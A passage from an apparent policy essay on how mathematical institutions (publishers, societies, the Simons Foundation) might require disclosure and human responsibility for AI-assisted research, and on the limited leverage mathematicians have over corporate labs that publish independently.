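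AGMAI describes a higher standard as one of the most important norms in mathematics: authors should understand their argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. Two leaders of a Dutch initiative on AI and mathematics likewise wrote that responsibility for understanding a result must "remain human" (Brune and van Erven, 2026). Their paper, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, is a draft for discussion at a workshop on December 4. A hiring committee or thesis examiner can test whether authors understand their argument by asking questions, which no repository can easily do.

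Publishers are in the best position to enforce disclosure. Springer told one journal's editorial board, which includes De Bie, that it would require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of the year. If other large publishers follow, most mathematicians will have to write such statements whether or not they signed anything. Evidence from other sciences suggests that editors will also need to ask about papers whose statements look incomplete.

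The IMU has the widest reach, but it can only make recommendations. The American Mathematical Society and the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics have published related guidance and run journals, so they could make following their guidance a condition of publication. An international standard would also need participants from more regions, since all 16 members of the Leiden group worked in Europe or the United States.

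The Simons Foundation could move faster than any of them, because it can write rules into its grants without waiting for the profession to agree. It could require grantees to disclose the model they used and what the company gave them, and to explain their results in public. The rules would bind only grantees, but this would test them on real projects before journals adopted them.

None of this applies to a company that publishes on its own website. OpenAI did not need a journal to release its 722 manuscripts, and arXiv cannot stop it from posting papers on its own site. The Leiden group acknowledged that mathematicians have no recognized role in corporate decisions and called for public regulation. Until such regulation exists, mathematicians' main leverage is that a lab needs their journals, talks and citations if it wants its results to become part of mathematics.
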